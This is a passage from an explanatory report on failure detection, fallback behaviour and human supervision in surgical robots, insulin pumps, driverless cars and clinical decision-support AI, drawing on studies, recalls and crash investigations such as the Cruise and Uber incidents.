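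The robot removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the learned controller moved it, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week of observation.

Before the live operations, Yee and colleagues compared five controller designs in a simulator and found that how accurately a design copied recorded movements was a poor guide to its safety. As they retrained more of the image-processing network, the average error on those movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The design with the lowest average error was the most dangerous of the five. Each design had only 16 runs, but the rise is too large to put down to chance.

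### Comparing each movement with its expected result

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes FoMo-FD, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It learns how the camera view normally changes after a given series of commands, and raises an alarm when the real change is too unusual.

1. An image network reduces each camera image to 2,048 numbers.
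2. A world model takes the last four images and the next four commands. From successful demonstrations, it has learned which images tend to come four steps later.
3. Once the robot has carried out the commands, FoMo-FD scores how unusual the actual image is.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the highest score from 19 successful runs of the same task. This is conformal calibration with a tolerated false alarm rate of 5%.

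The scoring relies on a technique called flow matching. In training, the developers take some random noise *x*₀ and the image that really came next, *x*₁, and mix them in varying proportions τ:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\, x_1$$

The network learns to predict the direction from noise to image, *x*₁ − *x*₀, given the mixture, the earlier images and the commands. Following these directions step by step turns fresh noise into a plausible next image. FoMo-FD follows them backwards, from the actual image to the noise that would have produced it, ε̂. The score is

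$$r = \left\|\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sigma}\right\|^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A normal image leads back to typical noise, while an abnormal one leads back to noise that would hardly ever occur.

An example with one number instead of 2,048 shows the effect. Suppose that after a command to lift, a needle normally rises by 10 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and that σ is 1. A rise of 11 mm maps to a noise value of 0.5 and scores 0.25. If the needle is slipping and rises only 4 mm, the noise value is −3 and the score is 9. The commands matter because a motionless needle is normal when the robot has not been commanded to lift it.

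### Twenty kinds of failure

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on four tasks with the research version of the da Vinci. They simulated two of the tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and used a real robot and synthetic tissue for the other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube. The test included 80 successful runs and 320 failures of 20 kinds. The controller produced 90 of the failures, and the researchers caused the other 230, for instance by opening the gripper, shifting the tissue or covering the image with simulated blood.

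With a camera on the robot's wrist, one trained FoMo-FD model detected 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of the 80 successful runs (2.5%). Four models trained from different random starts detected an average of 93.4% of failures and raised false alarms in an average of 4.7% of successful runs.

FoMo-FD caught 98.7% of the failures that the researchers caused but only 87.8% of the natural ones. The researchers caused failures by opening the gripper on purpose, which won't happen in an operation, so the second figure is the better guide to real use. In half of the 14 missed failures, the robot had lined the ring up badly with the post. FoMo-FD scores only eight images at a time, which span less than a second on the real robot, so a ring carried slowly and smoothly to the wrong place may never look abnormal.

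The position of the camera made an even larger difference. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, FoMo-FD caught only 46.2% of the failures, though without any false alarms. Most operations with a da Vinci rely on an endoscope, and the SRT-H team had to add wrist cameras to its instruments. It is unknown how well FoMo-FD would work through an endoscope.

A clock had matched an earlier monitor on most tasks because failing runs lasted longer, and Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with a clock. But run length can't explain why one camera view revealed twice as many failures as the other, because both cameras recorded the same runs.

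They also tried a version of the uncertainty score that Ward and colleagues had used to detect dropped cables. With the wrist camera, it caught 4.1% of the failures. Their version measured the spread of 16 sampled predictions, whereas the original network estimates the spread directly. Still, the result suggests that the success with cables may not carry over to other robots, since a model can assign low uncertainty to a wrong prediction of what happens next.

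### What can an instrument do in one second?

FoMo-FD's alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, counting only the failures it caught. The delay varied widely. It was 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost hold of the tissue, 2.33 seconds for the misaligned ring, and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. The simulations ran at about a fifth of real speed, so their delays are hard to interpret. The average for the two physical tasks alone works out to about 0.86 seconds.

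The distance an instrument covers before the alarm is its speed multiplied by the delay. Yee and colleagues limited their robot to 50 mm per second, so at full speed an instrument could travel

$$50 \times 0.98 = 49 \text{ mm}$$

Instruments usually move much more slowly near tissue, but even at 5 mm per second the distance would be about 5 mm, more than the 1.5 to 3 mm navigation errors that concern sinus surgeons. The arm also needs time to respond. Based on the response times Yee and colleagues measured, an arm moving at 50 mm per second would travel roughly another 14 mm if the software simply froze its target position.

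An electric current can do damage without any movement. In the three successful rabbit operations, the controller cut through the appendix by applying current for a total of 3.0 to 4.6 seconds, so one second is between a fifth and a third of the cutting time. If the jaws held the wrong tissue, an alarm that took the average time to sound would come after the burn had begun.

A one-second delay is acceptable for some failures but not others. A dropped needle does little harm in that time, and the robot or a surgeon can pick it up again. A cut, like an insulin dose, can't be undone, so the check has to come before the cut. Yee and colleagues' robot could switch on the current only if the controller's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, and the operator had enabled the system. These conditions guard against stray commands but don't test whether the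 right tissue is between the jaws, so the surgeon still had to judge that.

### Detectors trained on labelled mistakes

Another approach is to train a detector on many examples of errors. Homa Alemzadeh, who led the study of 14 years of robotic surgery reports, and several colleagues had earlier developed detectors that looked for errors in the instruments' movements, taking into account the surgeon's gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) adds video and written descriptions of what the surgeon is doing and what could go wrong. The new detector takes two seconds of data at a time and outputs the probability that the data contain an error.

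It was trained and tested on recordings of people operating robots.

On 67 bench trials of suturing and needle passing, the method reached an F1 score of 0.760, compared with 0.719 for a network that used only the images. On videos of suturing in real operations, it reached 0.746, compared with 0.590 for the image-only network. Each calculation took about 36 milliseconds, so most of the delay would come from collecting the two seconds of data.

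The results on real operations are weaker than the F1 score suggests. The detector classified 62.3% of the two-second windows correctly. Roodabeh and colleagues note that about 40% of the windows in that data set contain an error, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 60% of the time. They therefore prefer the F1 score, which gives no credit for windows correctly left alone. For the same reason, the F1 score is a poor measure of how often the detector would interrupt a surgeon who was doing nothing wrong.

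A detector trained with labels can learn to recognize mistakes that involve no sudden change. In one video, such a detector missed the first error but identified, with high confidence, a needle held at the wrong angle and a needle slipping in bloody tissue. FoMo-FD might well miss a bad angle if the movement that followed looked normal.

The drawback is that someone has to recognise and label each kind of error beforehand. The labelled errors also come from human operators. A learned controller may fail in ways a surgeon wouldn't, such as carrying on with a stitch after dropping the needle, and a detector trained on data from surgeons may have no example of this.

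### Disagreement between controllers

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Thompson, Koe and colleagues applied the ensemble method to a robot that pulls soft tissue into a desired shape. They trained five copies of a controller on a simulated box-shaped object and tested them on chicken and beef tissue. When the task resembled the training, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. With a poor grasping point, an unfamiliar shape or a goal that needed several different movements, it succeeded in one of 15 trials.

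The change in disagreement between the five copies after the first movement distinguished success from failure, but the amount of disagreement hardly did. In successful runs, the disagreement usually fell as the tissue began to take shape. Thompson and colleagues therefore had the robot call for a human if the disagreement about position did not fall by a set amount.

In 40 further trials, the robot would have failed 21 times without help. The method caught 19 of these failures and called for help unnecessarily in four of the other 19 trials, a false alarm rate of 21.1%. Adding a second test, for disagreement about the gripper's rotation, caught one more failure but raised the false alarm rate to 47.4%.

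This method can warn earlier than FoMo-FD because it decides after a single movement, before the robot has gone far wrong. For the same reason, it can't catch a problem that begins later, such as tissue slipping out of the gripper halfway through. Huang and colleagues tested a version that checks throughout the run, using three copies of their own controller. It detected 32.2% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. The table compares this version with FoMo-FD on some of those failures.

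| Failure | FoMo-FD, wrist camera | FoMo-FD, fixed camera | Disagreement between three controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Needle slipping in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring misaligned with the post | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Tissue lost from the gripper | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tube misaligned | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
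| Camera image frozen | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Disagreement among the three controllers worked well for detecting dropped needles, perhaps because they had never learned what to do with an empty gripper. It failed completely to detect frozen images, where all three received the same ordinary-looking picture. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Thompson and colleagues, who used five controllers and a different task.

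Combining monitors helped most where FoMo-FD alone missed many failures. Huang and colleagues combined FoMo-FD with logpZO, the score for unfamiliar images that Ward and colleagues had also tested, and raised an alarm if either score was too high. With the fixed camera, detection rose from 46.2% to 64.1%, still without false alarms. With the wrist camera, detection rose only from 95.6% to 97.2%, and false alarms rose to 3.8%.

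### From test bench to patient

None of these three studies tested its monitor on a learned controller operating on a live animal or patient. The rabbit operations relied on fixed limits and a supervising surgeon instead. Little testing of any kind has been done on living bodies. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons autonomously. Of these, 62% used artificial models of the body, and the rest were split evenly between simulation and tissue removed from a body.

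Living tissue could cause errors in a camera-based monitor that synthetic tissue does not. Yee and colleagues trained a network to recognise the phase of the operation from video, but with the endoscope they used on the rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon had to press a key. FoMo-FD also learns from video, and a single operator provided all its demonstrations. Breathing, bleeding, smoke from electrosurgery or another surgeon's style could make normal movements look abnormal, or make abnormal ones harder to detect.

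Patients also differ from one another far more than the test tasks did. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of their pig organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A surgeon may not discover such an artery until the operation is under way. Ideally, a monitor would raise an alarm as soon as the artery came into view. But FoMo-FD's threshold comes from 19 successful runs of the same task, and its limit on false alarms holds only if the next patient resembles those in the earlier runs.

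## What should the system do once it detects trouble?

An alarm prevents harm only if something safer happens next. A fallback is what the system does when it stops relying on its main controller. Stopping is the simplest fallback and often a good one, since a robot arm that isn't moving can't cut anything. But stopping can injure a person who depends on the machine to keep running.

### Insulin pumps that stopped for no reason

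In November 2026 the FDA announced the recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that falsely reported blockages in insulin flow. According to Newsroom America, the pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries associated with the problem and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, according to the part of its database entry reproduced in Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026). Neither account describes the blockage detector as machine learning, so the recall is evidence about alarms and fallbacks in a control loop, not about learned models. Neither gives the number of pumps in use, so the injury rate is unknown.

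Stopping an insulin pump during a real blockage makes sense because the trapped insulin could later come through all at once, as with the Medtronic cartridge fault. But stopping for a false alarm causes the same lack of insulin that a real blockage would.

The damage depends on how quickly someone responds. The wearer in the earlier example needs one unit of background insulin an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL over four hours. If the wearer restarts the pump after ten minutes, the missing insulin leaves glucose only about 8 mg/dL higher. If the wearer sleeps through the alarm for six hours, glucose will be about 200 mg/dL higher by morning.

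Tandem pumps have also stopped in response to apparent faults in parts that play no role in delivering insulin. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* covers an earlier Mobi recall, in which software wrongly detected a failure in the motor that makes the pump vibrate during alerts. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and lost contact with the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025.

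In another pump model, the t:slim X2, a faulty speaker could stop insulin delivery and also silence the alarm meant to warn the wearer. According to the FDA, Tandem planned a software update to detect speaker failure earlier and add persistent vibration alerts. Shutting down a pump that can no longer warn its wearer makes some sense, but the wearer needs a warning more urgently once the insulin stops.

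### A car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

The usual fallback for a driverless car is to reach a "minimal risk condition" by slowing down, pulling over or stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that this approach assumes less movement means less risk of an accident. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, says the name is misleading because the industry standard requires only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not the lowest possible risk.

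On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and released a redacted version of the findings (Cruise, 2024). The times below come from that version and Koopman's reconstruction.

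| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, and later reaches 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

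According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise designed the software to pull the car over after many collisions and keep it in place after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the front bumper hit the pedestrian first, but the software registered a side impact and so directed the car to pull over.

Exponent traced the mistake to a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position. Koopman notes that the car's own body hid much of the area around her from its laser sensors. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause, but with a correct map the car would probably have stayed where it was.

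The fallback therefore relied on the same mistaken estimate of the car's surroundings as the driving it replaced. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and the software had already lost track of the pedestrian. A second or third fallback using the same estimate would not have helped.

The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, evidence that did not depend on that estimate. Koopman writes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. Even when the car stopped, the software had not identified the problem. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

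Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving again. It waited about a twentieth of a second. The staff connected roughly three seconds later, so a short pause would probably have let them see what had happened. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over quickly because people had criticised its cars for stopping and blocking traffic. Blocked traffic was a real problem, but a few more seconds in the lane would have added little to it.

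Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a check for broken parts would not have prevented the dragging. Koopman says the car's earlier prediction of the pedestrian's path used machine learning, but neither Koopman nor Cruise says whether the collision detector did. The crash is therefore stronger evidence about fallbacks than about learned models. Koopman advises readers to assume that the investigation, which Cruise paid for, presents the company as favourably as possible.

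### How much time does each fallback need?

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. But analysis takes time, and a system has to choose a fallback that can take effect before the harm occurs.

| Fallback | Time scale | Works if | Main danger |
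|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Under a second for a surgical arm, seconds for a car; a pump stops at once, but earlier doses act for hours | Standing still is safe until help arrives | Blocked traffic, an unfinished cut, or hours without insulin |
| Hold the last safe action | Immediate, but safe for only a second or so in a moving car | The interruption is short | Conditions change while the action stays the same |
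| Switch to a simpler controller | One control cycle | The measurements are sound and the plant can still recover | Both controllers use the same faulty sensor |
| Degrade, for example by driving slowly | Seconds to hours | Enough of the system still works | The remaining functions share the fault |
| Hand over to a person | Seconds if the person is watching, hours if asleep | Someone is ready and can see the problem | Nobody responds in time |
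| Convert to conventional surgery | Minutes | The patient can tolerate the delay | The team has not practised the change |

Holding the last action sounds cautious, but it can fail very quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and loses its camera images just as the road begins to bend, with a radius of 200 metres. If the car keeps its wheels straight, its distance from the centre of the lane after *t* seconds is about

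$$\frac{(20t)^2}{2\times 200} = t^2 \text{ metres}$$

That is one metre after one second and four metres after two. Most cars have less than a metre to spare on each side of their lane. A pump can hold an action for much longer, up to 30 minutes in the predecessor to GlucOS.

A degraded system does less than usual but keeps operating. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that after some faults a car has to keep driving in a limited way, while after others it only has to reach a safe stop. A car that loses power in a tunnel should respond differently from one that loses a rear camera on an empty street. Details such as stopping time also matter. Exponent described the Cruise car's final stop as immediate, but the car took three seconds to come to rest.

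Handing over to a person may leave that person with only bad options. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes a car that has stopped in its lane because it reached the limits of the conditions its designers planned for. A remote operator can leave it in traffic or move it slowly to the hard shoulder, outside those limits, and both risks may be unacceptable. If the car had stopped on the hard shoulder, the risk of staying there would have been only slightly above the accepted level, and the operator could have taken longer to decide. Where the car stops therefore affects how much a person can do afterwards, however well they take over.

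If a fallback is slow, the system usually also needs a fast one to protect the person in the meantime. For example, a surgical team has to remove the robot's instruments from the patient before converting to conventional surgery, so the arms must first stop without pulling on tissue. There are more options when an insulin monitor predicts a hazard hours ahead, and KnowSafe uses that time to plan a series of corrective doses.

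### When is intervening worth the cost?

Every fallback costs something when nothing was wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the system will fail if it continues, *F* the cost of a failure that nobody prevents, and *S* the cost of a needless intervention. Assume for now that an intervention avoids the whole cost of a failure. Continuing then costs *pF* on average, and intervening costs (1 − *p*)*S*. Intervening is better when

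$$(1-p)S < pF, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{S}{S+F}$$

If *F* is 100 and *S* is 5, the threshold is about 5%. If *S* is 50, it rises to 33%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *F* to *S*, so the choice of units doesn't matter.

A pump's *S* depends on how long the insulin stays off. For a pause of a few minutes, *S* might be 0.5, and a 0.5% chance of a real blockage would justify the pause. If the wearer could be asleep and the pause might last all night, *S* might be 50, and the probability of a blockage would have to be above 33%. A pump could therefore pause on weak evidence, test the flow again, and stay off only if the evidence of a blockage had become stronger. Similarly, in surgery, freezing the arms for a second requires much less evidence than converting the operation.

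The simple rule has to change if the fallback comes late or does harm of its own. Let *G* be the cost that remains when a failure really was coming and the system used its fallback. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{S}{S+F-G}$$

as long as *G* is smaller than *F*. With *S* at 5, *F* at 100 and an alarm so late that half the harm remains (*G* = 50), the threshold rises from 5% to 9%. If *G* is as large as *F*, the fallback is no better than continuing, and no probability of failure can justify it.

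Once it had stopped, the Cruise car had at least two fallbacks, pulling over and standing still. Pulling over does little harm after a minor bump and gets the car out of traffic. But with a person underneath the car, pulling over had a far higher *G* than standing still. A correct estimate of *p* would not have helped the software choose between them, because the software had misjudged how much harm pulling over would do.

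### What if the probability is uncertain?

The rule requires a probability of failure, which most monitors don't produce. The probability of failure after an alarm depends on how often the system fails. If a robot fails in one run in 100, the chance of failure after a FIPER alarm is only 2.6%, which is below the 5% threshold. The monitor's designers can measure the failure rate in their own tests, but epistemic uncertainty is greatest in unfamiliar conditions, for which they have no measured rate.

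Even a long investigation may give only a rough estimate of risk. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and running simulations to estimate how often its collision detector could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury. Its estimate was once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Suppose the evidence shows only that *p* is between 1% and 7%, with *F* at 100 and *S* at 5. The threshold of 4.8% falls inside that range, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. A designer who plans for the highest probability will have the system intervene. Another might compare the largest avoidable loss from each choice, as in the safety-reserve formula. If *p* is 7%, continuing loses 2.35 more on average than intervening. If *p* is 1%, intervening loses 3.95 more on average than continuing. The second designer would therefore have the system continue, given the same evidence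 and the same losses as the first.

A follower of de Finetti would avoid the problem by averaging over the range, weighting each value by how credible it seems. For a single decision that can't wait, only this average matters, and the original rule works unchanged. But if the system can wait, the source of the uncertainty matters as well.

The two devices described earlier were equally likely to fail, one at random and the other because of a possible flaw. If that probability is 4%, both should continue without further information, because continuing loses 4 units on average and intervening loses 4.8. But a quick test for the flaw could avoid the second device's whole expected loss, so the test is worth up to 4 units for that device and nothing for the first.

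Pausing to check can therefore be the best response to epistemic uncertainty, provided that pausing is safe and the check is fast enough. A pump wearer can do a fingerstick test within minutes. The Cruise car had already stopped and could have waited for its remote staff. A surgical robot about to cut a duct can also pause, but only before its blades close.

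## Can the human be relied on to catch what the machine misses?

In many systems, a person is the last fallback. That person can prevent harm only by noticing the problem, understanding it and acting in time. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected only after the car had started to drag the pedestrian. In an earlier crash, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the car's design depended on a human supervisor, who was not watching the road.

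### The Uber crash in Tempe

A Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

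| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
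| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay in braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore kept registering the pedestrian as a new object. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

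The changing labels were a sign of epistemic uncertainty, much like disagreement between the models in an ensemble, and a monitor could have responded to them by slowing the vehicle. The NTSB mentions machine learning as part of developing automated driving but doesn't say how this classifier worked. The rules about earlier positions and braking were ordinary design choices, so the crash is only partly evidence about learned models.

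By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator heard no alert when the delay began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during it. By then, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian.

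The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Each layer of protection depended on another: the path prediction on a stable label, and the braking delay on an attentive operator. The operator had little reason to expect a failure, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and she had completed it 73 times with the automation on. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement,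 assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each test car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had a rule against operators using phones and kept a camera pointed at each of them, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Their checks from April 2017 to February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

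The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

### Why supervision weakens as automation improves

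Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failures require, usually because it seldom fails. In research cited by the NTSB, people detected a smaller share of failures when failures were rarer. The Uber operator chose to watch a show, which is different from trying to pay attention and failing, but dozens of uneventful trips can make that choice seem safe.

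*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained the problem decades before the crash, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest. Operators then have to watch for failures and take over when one occurs, which can be harder than running the process by hand.

Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A traditional remedy is to make them write down the readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

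Skill also fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while someone out of practice tends to overshoot and then overcorrect, so the process swings around its target. The operator may then be unable to tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal operation, because something has usually already gone wrong.

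Understanding the situation also takes time. Some operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to decide without that background. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for a fault until it no longer could. A pump with a misreading sensor can hide a problem in a similar way.

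Better automation can still make a system safer. The rate of unprevented failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor misses. Suppose a system fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures, leaving one unprevented failure per 1,000 hours. An improved version fails once in 1,000 hours, but the supervisor, now less attentive, misses 50%. That leaves one unprevented failure per 2,000 hours, which is half the original rate even though the machine fails a tenth as often. If the supervisor had originally missed only 1%, the improved version would have made unprevented failures five times as common.

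### Taking over a car in a few seconds

An alarm removes the need for constant watching, but the driver still has to work out what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A warning timed for the average driver would leave much slower drivers too little time.

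Even a warning much longer than average may not be enough. In *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), drivers read a text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the other lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot after three seconds.

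Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 (44%) collided with something, usually the first of the faster cars. Most of the 63 who avoided a collision stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass. They also remembered the surrounding traffic better on average. This suggests that many of the drivers who collided had time to act but had not understood where the other cars were.

Schnebelen and colleagues chose a scenario that had split drivers fairly evenly in an earlier study, so the 44% does not estimate how often drivers would crash on real roads. Still, the result shows that a short reaction time can be a poor guide to whether a driver succeeds. A statistical model using measures such as spatial memory, hand-eye coordination and annual mileage predicted the outcome correctly for 71% of drivers, compared with 56% for simply predicting that everyone would succeed. Such tests would therefore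 be a weak basis for choosing supervisors.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two real cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. A driver with the average takeover time would respond roughly two seconds after the car had crossed the line.

### Doctors who receive unsafe advice

People may do better when they have minutes to think. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning system that suggests treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For each four-hour period, it suggests a dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A doctor decides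 whether to follow each suggestion.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would reject dangerous advice of this kind. The researchers wrote the advice to control how safe it was, so the results do not show how often the real AI Clinician makes mistakes. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each assessed six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a patient chart, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses for the next hour, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their doses. They also said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

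The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (the detection rate, in the terms used for run-time monitors) and 29% of the safe ones (the false alarm rate). In 92% of unsafe cases, they would have either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Some of the false alarms may reflect real disagreement about treatment. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

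These figures are encouraging, but the conditions favoured the doctors. The unsafe doses were extreme, and there was no time pressure. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had less chance to become complacent than they would with a system that rarely erred. They had also examined the patient and chosen a dose before seeing the advice, which gave them an independent answer to compare it with.

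Explanations of the advice seemed to help less than one might expect. Festor and colleagues found that the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked more at the AI's screen after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but no more at the explanations on it or at the patient's chart or monitor. Other staff could also weaken a doctor's check on the AI. Two junior doctors accepted unsafe advice after the nurse, following a script, argued for it.

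### When people stop answering alarms

Uber delayed its car's braking because of false alarms. People who get too many alarms can similarly ignore them or switch them off, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Even correct alarms can cause it if they come often enough.

*The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* surveyed 838 users of diabetes devices. Of those with automated insulin delivery, 49% had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of those who used only a glucose sensor. About 40% of users with automated delivery found the alarms annoying often or always, compared with 29% of sensor-only users. People with diabetes that is harder to manage might be more likely to choose automation, so the survey doesn't prove that automation caused these differences. Most users of automated delivery (60%) still rated the alarms as effective often or always.

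Annoyance matters most for safety when it stops people from responding. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* cites an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted to not responding when a child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* notes that alarms at night may disturb the wearer's partner more than the wearer, who often stays asleep.

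Some people stop using the automation altogether. *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults using Medtronic's 670G, an early automated system, had stopped within 12 months, and 30% of children within six months. The reasons included excess alarms, sensor errors and frequent fingerstick tests.

Newer systems do much better. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports that more than 100,000 users of the later Medtronic 780G spent 90% of the time in automated mode. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed roughly 100 people who started using another system, the Omnipod 5, and nine stopped within a year. It lists no one who stopped because of alarms, though there were four reports of alarm fatigue. Continued use doesn't show that people answer every alarm, but it suggests that the 670G's high dropout rate came from its design rather than from automated delivery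 in general.

### When people do rescue the system

About 19 minutes before the crash, the Uber car warned its operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could act quickly after a clear request but missed a hazard that she had to find on her own. In another Uber test car, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane. The test car hit a parked car instead, which was probably much less dangerous than a head-on collision.

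*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) describes two weeks in which caregivers repeatedly had to step in to correct a 10-year-old's glucose levels. Pressure on the child's glucose sensor caused inaccurate readings, an ordinary sensor problem unrelated to machine learning. The pump responded by stopping insulin, and glucose then rose too high. Caregivers had to make 18 manual corrections and intervened on 85.7% of the nights observed. This was a single case, selected because it had the problem, but it shows how a system can appear to work well because people keep losing sleep to correct it.

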